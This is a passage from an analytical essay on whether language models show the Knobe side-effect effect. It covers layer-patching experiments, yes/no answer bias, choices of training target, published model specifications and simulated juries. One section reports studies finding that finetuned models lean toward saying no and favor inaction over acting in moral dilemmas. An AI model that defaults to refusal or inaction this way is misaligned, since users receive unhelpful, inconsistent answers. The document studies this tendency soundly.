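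An effect that appears only after finetuning could mean that the model has started to use a part of the prompt it previously ignored. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) reports such a change in Llama-3-8B, which was tested on simple two-player games. The pretrained version chose its moves mainly by the order in which the prompt listed them, and the behavior that the prompt described as preferred had no influence on it. The finetuned version responded to both.

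Raimondi and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which slightly changes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. They averaged the activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the model produces its rating, and subtracted the average for helpful stories from the average for harmful ones. The two averages differed strongly in the middle and later layers of the finetuned models but hardly differed in any layer of the pretrained models.

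They take this as evidence that the finetuned models encode the bias in particular layers. But the stories differ in whether babies die or benefit, and any model that used the story to choose its rating would need some trace of that difference at the point where it answers. The pretrained models showed no such difference, which is what we would expect if their ratings had little to do with the story.

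The objection shows that the experiment needs stories with undisputed answers, not that pretrained models have a hidden Knobe effect. Quillien and German's sentences would work, since nearly everyone agrees that Anne waters her plants intentionally but doesn't sweat intentionally. If a pretrained model rated the watering 8 and the sweating 1, and still rated harmful and helpful side effects alike, Raimondi and colleagues' reading would be hard to dispute. If it rated everything 4, the lack of a gap between harmful and helpful side effects would not be evidence either way. Researchers could also put a few correctly answered examples in the prompt, none about side effects, to give the pretrained model a pattern to continue.

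The four larger pretrained models all had positive gaps, up to 0.51 in Gemma-2-9B. This is weak evidence that they had already learned a slight asymmetry from text, mostly hidden by noise, but the gaps could also come from quirks of the 80 stories.

### Replacing the activations at one layer

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the effect without retraining the models, by a method called layer patching. A finetuned model has the same layers as the pretrained model it came from, so activations from one fit into the other. For a given layer *l*, the procedure is:

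1. Run a story through the pretrained model and record its activations at layer *l*.
2. Run the same story through the finetuned model, but replace its activations at layer *l* with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers of the finetuned model finish the work and produce a rating.

If P₁₋ₗ stands for the pretrained model's layers up to *l*, and F stands for the finetuned model's layers after *l*, the rating for a story *x* is

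rating = F(P₁₋ₗ(*x*))

They did this one layer at a time in each of three models to find the layer that left the smallest gap. The best patch reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that changing a single critical layer is enough to eliminate the effect.

The phrase "a single layer" is misleading because, as the formula shows, the activations at layer *l* depend on every layer up to that point. The patch therefore discards everything that finetuning did in any of those layers. If *l* is the last layer, the patched model is the pretrained one with a different final step, and its gap should be near zero because the pretrained model's was. So we should expect a small gap after patching a late layer.

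Raimondi and colleagues further tested the patches at layers 11, 15 and 19, around or below the middle of models with 32 or 42 layers. These results are more informative because many finetuned layers come after the patch and still do not restore the asymmetry. They suggest that the later layers depend on something that finetuning changed in the earlier ones. That could be the asymmetry itself or how the finetuned model represents the task in the prompt.

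The near-zero gap after patching is also a little suspicious. Pretrained Gemma-2-9B had a gap of 0.51 and the finetuned version had one of 3.83, yet the patched model, which combines the two, had a gap of 0.03. If patching only restored the pretrained model's judgment, the gap should have returned to about 0.5. The later layers may have produced nearly the same number for every story because they received activations unlike those they were trained on. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the two averages behind it, so readers can't tell whether the patched model rates harm and help fairly or gives every story nearly the same rating.

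The way Raimondi and colleagues chose the layer may also explain part of it. They picked from more than thirty layers using the same 80 stories on which they report its success, so the smallest gap is likely to be partly luck. Choosing the layer on 40 stories and testing it on the other 40 would have avoided this.

The paper reports losses of only around 1% on four standard tests of ability, which were run to check that patching does no wider damage. The averages match that figure, but some individual tests do not. The table shows the share of correct answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

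| | MMLU: pretrained | MMLU: patched | MMLU: finetuned | TruthfulQA: pretrained | TruthfulQA: patched | TruthfulQA: finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.681 | 0.451 | 0.534 | 0.541 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.426 | 0.461 | 0.559 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.690 | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.602 |

Mistral's TruthfulQA score fell by almost ten percentage points, but its average barely changed because its scores rose on two other tests, including MMLU, where the pretrained version had outscored the finetuned one. On MMLU, all three patched models scored much closer to their pretrained versions than to their finetuned ones, whether that was an improvement or a loss. So the patch undid a good deal of finetuning in general. Llama is the best case for a more selective effect, since it lost the asymmetry but kept nearly all of its TruthfulQA gain.

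None of the four tests checks whether the patched models can still distinguish intended harm from accidents. A developer would need to know that before using the method, because a model that could no longer do so would also have a gap of zero.

### A plain error for comparison

Some tendencies of models are mistakes whatever one thinks about intention. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to decide moral dilemmas or give advice on them, and compared the answers with people's. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and illustrates one finding with an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer no both when asked whether you should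 leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping.

Cheung and colleagues call this a yes–no bias. We can tell without a theory of ethics that the two answers can't both be right, because leaving and staying are the only options. The people in the study didn't show the bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

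The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they favored doing nothing over acting. It is less clear whether this is an error. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes omission bias as the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful omission, and many moral philosophers defend a distinction of this kind, such as the one between killing and letting die. The paper also criticizes Cheung and colleagues for measuring the bias with only 13 pairs of stories and for framing it as a conflict between just two ethical theories.

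The Knobe effect is closer to omission bias in this respect. "He harmed the environment intentionally" and "he did not help the environment intentionally" are about different chairmen and different outcomes, so a model can give both answers without contradicting itself. Calling the pair an error depends on a view about what acting intentionally requires.

A language model's bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can hide the Knobe effect. The bias shifts the answers to both stories in the same direction, so it can't create an asymmetry by itself, but it can mask one. A language model with a strong bias toward "no" would answer that neither chairman acted intentionally, so it would appear to follow the 1997 model. One with a strong bias toward "yes" would answer that both did, so it would appear to treat knowledge of a side effect as enough to make it intentional.

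Such biases are common in current models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models to separate the effects of the word "yes" or "no", the position of each option on the page, and the verdict itself. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, reversing the question shifted the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning by 0.91. Of this, 0.70 was a bias toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. The model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, seemed to have almost no bias when Huang reversed the question. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of 0.42 toward whichever letter meant "yes", whether the question was about approving of an action or opposing it.

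Numerical ratings of the same dilemmas were far more consistent across different wordings. Raimondi and colleagues' scale from 0 to 10 is better in this respect than the yes-or-no question in the original chairman cases. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it, which gave results close to the ratings. Free-form answers would suit the chairman cases well because a model could write "knowingly, but not on purpose".

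### Text, instructions or raters?

Cheung and colleagues report some evidence that finetuning causes both of the biases they found. According to PsyPost, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases in their fourth study, while the pretrained version and a model called Centaur showed neither. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers finetuned on about ten million answers from people in psychology experiments.

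The pretrained model may again have shown no bias only because it chose at random. Centaur is more informative because it was trained to answer questions like these. If it showed neither bias, then finetuning alone doesn't produce them, and the cause must be what developers reward when they turn a model into a chat assistant.

The Knobe effect may arise differently, because people show it strongly and a model trained on their answers should learn it. Raimondi and colleagues' results fit at least two explanations. Finetuning may teach the asymmetry, perhaps because raters prefer answers that treat the harm as intentional. Or the model may learn it in pretraining, from text in which "intentionally" mostly accompanies bad acts (as the corpus study found), and finetuning may only enable the model to apply it to a rating question. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less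 cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data, which would favor the second explanation if the corpus findings hold.

The size of the gap is weak evidence for the first explanation. Gemma-2-27B's gap of 6.07 is well above the human one, and its average rating for harm was 9.83, against 7.62 for people. Finetuning that rewards the majority's answer could exaggerate an asymmetry in this way, but so could always giving the most likely answer, regardless of where the model learned it.

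A cleaner experiment would take a pretrained model and finetune it on instructions with no moral content, such as summarizing reports, converting units and rating films from 0 to 10. If the rating gap appeared after this finetuning, raters' moral preferences couldn't be its source. If it appeared only after training on preferences about harm and blame, Raimondi and colleagues would be right about where it comes from. They can't tell which is true from their comparison, because the finetuned versions they used had been through every stage of finetuning before release.

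Models also can't settle the dispute about whether the asymmetry in people's answers depends on emotions such as anger. Even without an amygdala or anger, a language model could show the same asymmetry by copying the answers of angry people.

### A smaller gap can mean more mistakes

Raimondi and colleagues describe the Knobe effect as a bias, assuming that a good judge would rate harmful and helpful side effects as equally intentional. The 2025 study of patients with prefrontal damage, on which Dalbagno also worked, rests on the same assumption. Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, note that philosophers disagree about whether the effect is a bias.

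Even if the human tendency is an error, a model that gives harmful and helpful side effects the same rating isn't necessarily accurate. Suppose the correct rating is 10 for an intentional side effect and 0 for an unintentional one. Gemma-2-27B's ratings averaged 4.83 for harm and 4.44 for help before finetuning, and 9.83 for harm and 3.76 for help afterward. The table compares these averages with the correct ratings under each of the three concepts of intentional action that fit most people's answers. The last two columns give the average distance from the correct rating.

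| What the concept requires | Correct rating: harm | Correct rating: help | Error before finetuning | Error after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent aimed at the effect | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| The agent knew about the effect | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| He aimed at it, or it was bad and he knew about it | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Finetuning made the model less accurate if intentional action requires an aim, but more accurate under the other two concepts. One of those two requires only knowledge and treats harmful and helpful side effects alike. Someone who holds that concept should agree with Raimondi and colleagues that the asymmetry is a mistake, but should still prefer the finetuned model to the one those researchers call unbiased.

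Nothing inside the model can show which row is correct. Researchers could find the layer where an asymmetry arises, or show that a patch removes it, even if the asymmetry were correct, just as they could find and remove the activations that let a model tell poison from medicine. Knobe expressed a similar reservation about people in 2003, when he wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on whether side effects are truly intentional. A model's judgments have no more authority, since it learned the word from ordinary language and then from people's ratings.

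## Descriptive and normative training targets

A developer can't determine the right concept of intentional action from people's answers or a model's activations, but still has to choose a training target. The target can be descriptive, matching people's judgments, or normative, following a stated standard.

### The case for matching what people say

Users will take "intentionally" in its ordinary sense when a model uses it. Suppose a developer trains a model to use the word only for effects that the agent aimed at. A woman who lives by a polluted river tells the model that a company's chairman went ahead despite a clear warning, and asks whether he polluted the river intentionally. The model answers no, because pollution wasn't his goal. She will probably take this as an excuse for him, so the model has misled her even though its answer is correct in the sense it was trained to use.

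Philosophers still disagree about when side effects are intentional, so any rule the developer picks will apply one contested theory to everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for not training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society: doing so would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obedience rather than the meaning of words, but a developer who decides for everyone which harms are intentional also decides, to some extent, whom people should blame.

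A descriptive target is also easier to test. The developer can show new stories to new people and compare the model's answers with theirs. A developer who trains a model toward a philosophical theory can check only whether the model follows the theory, not whether the theory is right.

### The case for correcting it

Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, and a model that matched their judgments would have accepted it too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not a sufficient basis for aligning AI systems. Those preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people with few options sometimes come to want only what they can get).

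At least two of these problems could affect ratings of the chairman. Some raters are misinformed because they mistake a side effect in the story for a means. The ratings are also underspecified, because a "yes" could mean that the chairman wanted the damage or only that he knew about it.

Scale makes such problems worse. A model may give the same answer to everyone who asks, whereas a juror who misjudges a defendant's state of mind affects one trial. Some of those who read the model's answers will rate other models or write text that later models learn from, so a common mistake could become more common through repetition alone. No one knows how strong this effect would be for a word like "intentionally".

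The weight these arguments deserve depends on the kind of question the model is answering. What most speakers say is close to decisive about the meaning of "bachelor", but not about whether slavery is wrong. "Did he harm the environment intentionally?" is partly about a word and partly about a man who may deserve blame. If the asymmetry is part of the word's meaning, the descriptive and normative targets largely coincide here, and the developer has little to correct. If it comes from a wish to blame the chairman, the two targets differ.

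The case for correction is therefore weaker here than for racial prejudice. People can usually name the standard that racial prejudice violates, but they disagree about what the standard is in the chairman case.

### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known attempt to train a model directly on ordinary moral judgments. A user describes a situation and the model returns a judgment of it. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their compilation of 1.7 million examples of what they call descriptive judgments about everyday situations. The examples came from existing datasets labeled by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and Jiang and colleagues kept those labels unchanged. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), in some cases all anyone knows about these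 workers is that they worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks.

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that even a very good model of this kind would have limited value. If it fits its data well and does well on new examples, its judgments will roughly match the distribution of answers in a poll of the population that supplied the data. There is no reason to expect more than that, or to think that Delphi has learned the general sense of ethics its oracular name suggests.

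This objection is right, but it applies to treating Delphi as an authority, not to descriptive targets in general. A developer who wants a poll has succeeded if the model reproduces one. Jiang and colleagues could fairly point out that they called the judgments descriptive themselves. But a user who is told "It's wrong" instead of "Most crowdworkers would call this wrong" can't know that only a poll supports the verdict. The same is true when a chatbot answers "yes, intentionally" because four in five raters would.

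The Norm Bank wasn't purely descriptive either. Jiang and colleagues included one of its sources to cover "unjust social biases such as racism and sexism", and calling a bias unjust applies a standard. Deciding which datasets go into a "descriptive" corpus, or which people count as qualified raters, involves normative choices. In the chairman case, those choices could include dropping raters who fail a comprehension check.

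*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* instead examined which moral theory Delphi's answers fit best. Agreement with people on particular cases may not show this. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by rules, would probably both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. A model that gives this ranking could have learned either theory. To tell the theories apart, a researcher has to ask whether killing the one person could ever be acceptable.

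### Four targets for the same two stories

The table uses the 82% and 23% from Knobe's first experiment to show how much the choice of target matters. It gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would answer "yes" to each story under four possible targets.

| Target | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution of people's answers | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Give the majority's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
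| Follow a standard that requires purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a standard that requires only knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on individual answers leads to the first row. Let *p* be the share of raters who say yes and *q* the probability that the model says yes. Training that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the raters' answers maximizes the average

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

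which is highest when *q* = *p*. For the harm story, it is about −0.47 when *q* is 0.82 and −0.84 when *q* is 0.99, so the model does worse by becoming nearly certain of the majority's answer. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi's training used this kind of objective or something similar.

Many developers would first reduce the ratings to the majority answer. If 82 of 100 raters said yes to the harm story, they would record a single "yes" and discard the rest, and they would likewise record a single "no" for the help story. This effectively sets *p*, and therefore the model's answer, to 1 for harm and 0 for help.

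Majority labeling widens the gap between the harm and help cases from 0.59 to 1, because it discards the answers of the 18% who denied that the harm was intentional and the 23% who said that the help was. So it doesn't preserve people's judgments. It doesn't correct them either, because it applies no standard to them and would have produced the opposite labels if the majority had gone the other way. The labels would happen to be correct if the asymmetric concept were right, but a developer who adopted them for that reason would have chosen a normative target and should defend it as one.

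Training on preferences between drafts can have a similar result without anybody deciding on majority labels. Suppose 82% of raters prefer the draft that answers yes to the harm story, and 23% prefer the one that answers yes to the help story. In the usual model of such choices, the difference in score between the "yes" and "no" drafts is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers "yes":

- Harm: ln(0.82 ÷ 0.18) ≈ 1.52
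- Help: ln(0.23 ÷ 0.77) ≈ −1.21

Training toward high scores usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior. If *s* is the difference in score and λ is the strength of the penalty, the model does best by multiplying its earlier odds of saying yes by *e*^(*s*/λ). For a model that initially said yes half the time, the results are as follows:

| Penalty λ | Harm | Help | Gap |
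|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 | almost 1 |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at λ = 1. With a weaker penalty, it moves toward the majority's answer on both stories, even though every rater's preference counted equally in the data. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation may help explain why some finetuned models show a wider gap than people do, and why GPT-4's answers about the chairmen never varied.

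A model trained to match the distribution of human answers, saying yes 82% of the time, gives 18 in every 100 users the minority's answer for reasons unrelated to them or their question. It would be more informative to tell each user that most people would call the harm intentional and about a fifth wouldn't. This describes the whole distribution and is true whichever concept of intentional action is right.

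### What people would say on reflection

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a system could align with, including people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A rater who picks the "yes" draft reveals a preference. The rater's ideal preference is the one they would have with better information or more thought. As a compromise, a developer could train the model to aim at the answers people would give on reflection. This would correct some mistakes through people's own judgment rather than a theory imposed on them.

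The compromise works well when raters have misread the story, for example by taking the damage for part of the chairman's plan. They can reread it and revise their answer, and hardly anyone would object to using the revised one. The compromise works much less well when reflection changes some people's answers and not others', which seems likely here. In the experiments on thinking time, more thought was associated with lower ratings of intentionality for harm but higher ones for help, and those changes support different concepts of intentional action.

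Suppose 100 people judge both chairmen and their answers match Knobe's percentages. If everyone who calls the help intentional also calls the harm intentional, then 59 people call only the harm intentional, 23 call both intentional and 18 call neither intentional. Suppose they all then think about it for an hour. Of the 59, 20 decide that foreseeing an effect, good or bad, is enough to make it intentional; 20 decide that neither effect was intentional because neither chairman aimed at it; and 19 keep their answers. Nobody else changes their mind. The numbers after reflection are invented but plausible.

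| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to harm only | 59 | 19 |
| Yes to both | 23 | 43 |
| No to both | 18 | 38 |
| Total yes to harm | 82 | 62 |
| Total yes to help | 23 | 43 |

After reflection, 81 of the 100 people give the same answer for both chairmen. But 62 still say the harm was intentional and 57 say the help wasn't, so majority labels would train the model to show the full asymmetry, which only 19 people still accept. If the developer also asked whether both chairmen should get the same answer, the majority would presumably say yes, and the three majority labels would contradict one another even though each person was consistent. Talat and colleagues, who also criticize averaging people's judgments, call Delphi an "inconsistent model of normative ethics", and combining consistent people's answers is one way to produce such a model.

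Counting only those who didn't change their minds doesn't solve the problem, since some of them have thought hard about the question and others haven't thought about it at all. The developer would also have to decide how much reflection is enough, who presents the arguments, and in what order, since people's answers may depend on which argument they heard last. If the developer guesses the result instead of running the exercise, the target is the developer's own theory presented as the public's judgment.

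Gabriel's own proposal requires less agreement than this. He favors aligning systems with principles that systematically combine the various targets. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. So people who will never agree about whether the chairman caused harm intentionally might still agree about how a model should talk about him. For example, the model could state what he knew, what he wanted and what he didn't care about before it uses the word "intentional". People who think that intention requires purpose and people who think that knowledge is enough could both accept this, because each would have the facts needed to apply their own concept.

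A rater could endorse that principle and still choose the draft that simply answers yes. Aligning with preferences therefore differs in practice from aligning with principles, and a dataset that contains only raters' choices can't capture the difference.

### What developers have published

Several large developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These are normative targets in the sense used here, because each company states a standard and trains its models toward it. That standard can, however, include deferring to the people the model serves.

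Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for its Claude models and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The January 2026 edition (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

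In the preface, Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" because human text plays such a large part in its training. It gives this as a reason for describing Claude with words like "virtue" and "wisdom". The same presumably applies to "intentionally", in which case a model would inherit the ordinary concept, including the asymmetry in the chairman case, unless someone trained it to do otherwise. But inheriting a concept by default is different from a developer choosing it as a training target.

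OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In its March post, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes, that a broad group of staff approves them, and that public feedback has prompted many of them. It also says that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence alone won't settle them.

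The new Spec comes close to a reflective target. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) direct the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model can point out, for example, that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Leaving the decision to the user avoids most of the difficulty about reflection, because the model doesn't have to predict where reflection would lead.

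The solution doesn't easily apply to the chairman. The user gets to decide what the email says and can reconsider before sending it. The chairman is a third party, and a model that has to say whether he acted intentionally must answer before people have finished reflecting on the question. It can still help the user reflect by pointing out that the chairman knew about the damage but wasn't trying to cause it.

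OpenAI gives more guidance on harm that a model itself foresees. Newsroom America reports that, under the Spec, minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The Spec also requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. In the March post, OpenAI lists considerations for controlling side effects, such as avoiding irreversible actions and reducing bad surprises. Mowshowitz regrets that the October revision made this control a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override.

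These rules don't require any view about intentional action, so a model could follow all of them and give either answer about the chairman. A model in the chairman's position would have to take the damage into account because it was foreseeable, whether or not anyone would call it intentional. The rules also require more care about harmful side effects than helpful ones, because people don't need protection from unexpected benefits. But the rules don't require the model to apply the same asymmetry when it describes what somebody did.

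OpenAI hopes that a clear public target will help people "tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A rule about foreseeable consequences can't tell them which the Knobe effect is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The chairman case would be a better example than most because respectable principles give conflicting answers about it.

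Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the newest and least settled of these documents. Microsoft published it on September 14, 2026, and it covers the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is intended to ensure that people keep meaningful control over superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is meant to guide development from 2027. In an interview, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

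Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is open to public consultation, so people outside the company can at least object to the standard before training begins. But people can keep full control of a model whose judgments differ from theirs, such as one that uses "intentionally" in a way most of them wouldn't.

### Recording the reasons before choosing the rule

A developer who wants to postpone choosing among the targets can collect data that keep them all available. The usual dataset records which of two drafts a rater preferred. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) explains that this is too little to recover a principle from, because a single preference might rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. That is a problem for methods such as Inverse Constitutional AI, which tries to infer the principles behind preferences.

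The same click on the "yes" draft for the harm story can come from someone who thinks that knowledge is enough for intention, someone who suspects that the chairman secretly wanted the damage, or someone who just likes the draft that gets to the point faster.

The alternative is to ask raters separately, for each story, what the agent knew, what he wanted, how much he cared, which norm he broke (if any) and how much blame or praise he deserves. Careful answers for the chairman cases might look like this:

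| Question | Harm story | Help story |
|---|---|---|
| Did he know the effect would follow? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the effect his goal, or a means to it? | No | No |
| How much did he care about it? | Not at all | Not at all |
| Which norm did he break? | Don't damage the environment | None |
| What does he deserve? | A good deal of blame | Little praise |

The developer can compute the label for "intentional" later from the ratings. A standard that requires knowledge uses only the first row, one that requires purpose uses only the second, and the asymmetric concept uses both plus the row about norms. Breaking a norm is a proxy for badness, which the developer could also ask about directly. If the rule changes, the developer can still use the old ratings. For a descriptive target, raters would also answer the original question, which uses the word "intentionally", and the developer would keep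 every answer instead of only the most common one.

*Beyond Preferences* also distinguishes contextual principles, which people form through experience with particular models, from general principles, which they hold in advance about how a model should behave. Both would be worth collecting here, because they can conflict. In the example of the hundred people, the judgments about each chairman contradicted the general view that both should get the same answer, and a developer who collected only one kind would have missed this.

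Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee independent answers, however, because the asymmetry also appears when people rate what the chairman wanted and knew. A rater who has decided that he is a bad man may let that judgment affect every rating in the table. If the ratings of desire and knowledge contain the asymmetry, a standard that ignores badness will still produce an asymmetric model.

The question of what each chairman knew has a correct answer, whatever "intentionally" means. In the story, the vice-president tells both chairmen equally plainly what will happen, so any difference in how much knowledge raters attribute to them is a mistake. As with harmful accidents, the size of the mistake would give the developer a rough estimate of how much the badness of a side effect distorts raters' other answers.

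The order of the questions also matters, because thinking about blame could affect how raters then answer a question about desire. Asking about blame last would help, and giving each question to a different group of raters would help more. But with separate groups, the developer could not see which combinations of views about knowledge, blame and intention individuals hold, and those combinations distinguished 81 people who treated both chairmen alike from a majority that seemed not to. A reasonable compromise would be to ask a few hundred people every question, in random order, and the rest one question each.

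All this makes each story several times as expensive to rate, which is hard to justify for requests like summarizing a report. But for stories about responsibility and harm, a model would need the extra detail to answer "he knew, and he didn't care, but it wasn't what he was after". A model that has to answer with a single yes or no will still need a rule for choosing between them.

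## What each account implies for three uses of a model

The best rule depends partly on how the model will be used. A lawyer may want to know how a jury will react to the chairman, an investigator may want to know what he is responsible for, and a company that lets a model act on its own needs it to handle side effects sensibly. The four accounts of the Knobe effect (emotion or blame, pragmatics, norms, and the concept itself) have different implications for these uses. Their defenders have mostly written about people, so the advice to developers is an inference from their accounts.

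### Predicting how people will judge

Wu (2026) reports in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* that some lawyers already rehearse trials in front of simulated juries, with a language model playing each juror. All four accounts imply that these models should keep the asymmetry. If most jurors would call the chairman's harm intentional, most simulated jurors should too, whether the real jurors are angry, avoiding an excuse, drawing an inference or using the word correctly.

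The asymmetry also has to be the right size, which depends on the population. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave one of the chairman cases to each of 2,295 people in a random sample of the German population. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, while 7.5% of those who read about the help called that intentional. The gap was 83 percentage points, compared with 59 among the people surveyed in the Manhattan park.

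Such differences matter because US criminal verdicts must be unanimous. Suppose a case depends on whether the defendant caused some harm intentionally, and twelve jurors vote independently before discussing it. If each has an 82% chance of saying yes, the chance that all twelve do is 0.82¹², or about 9%. If each has a 90.5% chance, it is about 30%. A model that always gives the majority's answer would predict a unanimous yes in both cases, and the lawyer would never see the answers likely holdouts would give. Real jurors influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

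People also differ within a population. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the gap was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and 7 points narrower among members of a religious community than among non-members. It was 11 points wider among managers. Many people would probably expect managers to go easier on a fellow executive, and a model that bases its simulated jurors on stereotypes might predict the same. Wu's simulated jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants from backgrounds like their own.

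However, these group comparisons were exploratory. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues could predict a person's answer almost as well from the story alone as when they also knew the person's age, job, religion and personality. A developer should therefore get the overall split in answers right before worrying about differences between groups.

Current models reproduce the direction of a human effect better than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three models stand in for 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The label shifted the ratings of all three models, as it had shifted people's. The effect was about as large in GPT-5.2 as in people, but in a small Llama model the label explained more than fifty times as much of the variation in ratings as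 it did in people.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also describes a tendency to overestimate effects, which has led some researchers to propose using models mainly to rank options. A lawyer could follow this advice by asking which of two arguments works better instead of the odds of acquittal. But even the ranking may depend on the model. Wu had 20 models decide 500 invented cases with and without a statement from the defendant, and scored each verdict's severity from 0 to 15. The statements made Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts 0.55 points milder on average and Qwen3's 0.59 points harsher, so a lawyer would get opposite answers from the two models about whether the client should speak.

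*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't stand in for people on scenarios too far from their training data. Those are also the scenarios where it matters which account is right. If anger drives the effect, shocking photographs should widen the gap. If people only want to avoid excusing the defendant, the gap should shrink when the court lets jurors say that he acted knowingly. If the norm account is right, the gap should shrink when the evidence already makes his attitude clear. A developer who wants good predictions in such cases can't rely on the usual percentages alone.

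Wrongly "correcting" the judgment here can mislead a lawyer. If the simulated jurors all accept that the defendant wasn't aiming at the damage, the lawyer may go to trial on that defense and find that most real jurors reject it. Preserving an unsound judgment doesn't make the prediction less accurate, because the prediction is about what jurors will say. It does harm only if someone reads the prediction as a finding about the defendant.

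### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

A model that assesses someone's responsibility has to do more than predict opinion. The law offers finer distinctions than "intentional" and "not intentional". The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. For the result of an action, they are roughly these:

- **Purposely:** causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
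- **Knowingly:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessly:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligently:** the person should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it grossly departs from reasonable care.

LawShelf, which offers online law courses, illustrates the difference between killing purposely and killing knowingly with the example of Wilma, who blows up a plane to kill two of its hundred passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, since she didn't want them dead but knew they would die.

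The chairman knowingly harms the environment, because the vice-president has told him that the program will harm it, but he does not harm it purposely. In Uttich and Lombrozo's version with a 25% chance of damage, he would be reckless at most. The helpful chairman likewise knowingly helps the environment. Defined this way, purpose and knowledge apply in the same way to harm and help, though courts rarely have a reason to ask about help.

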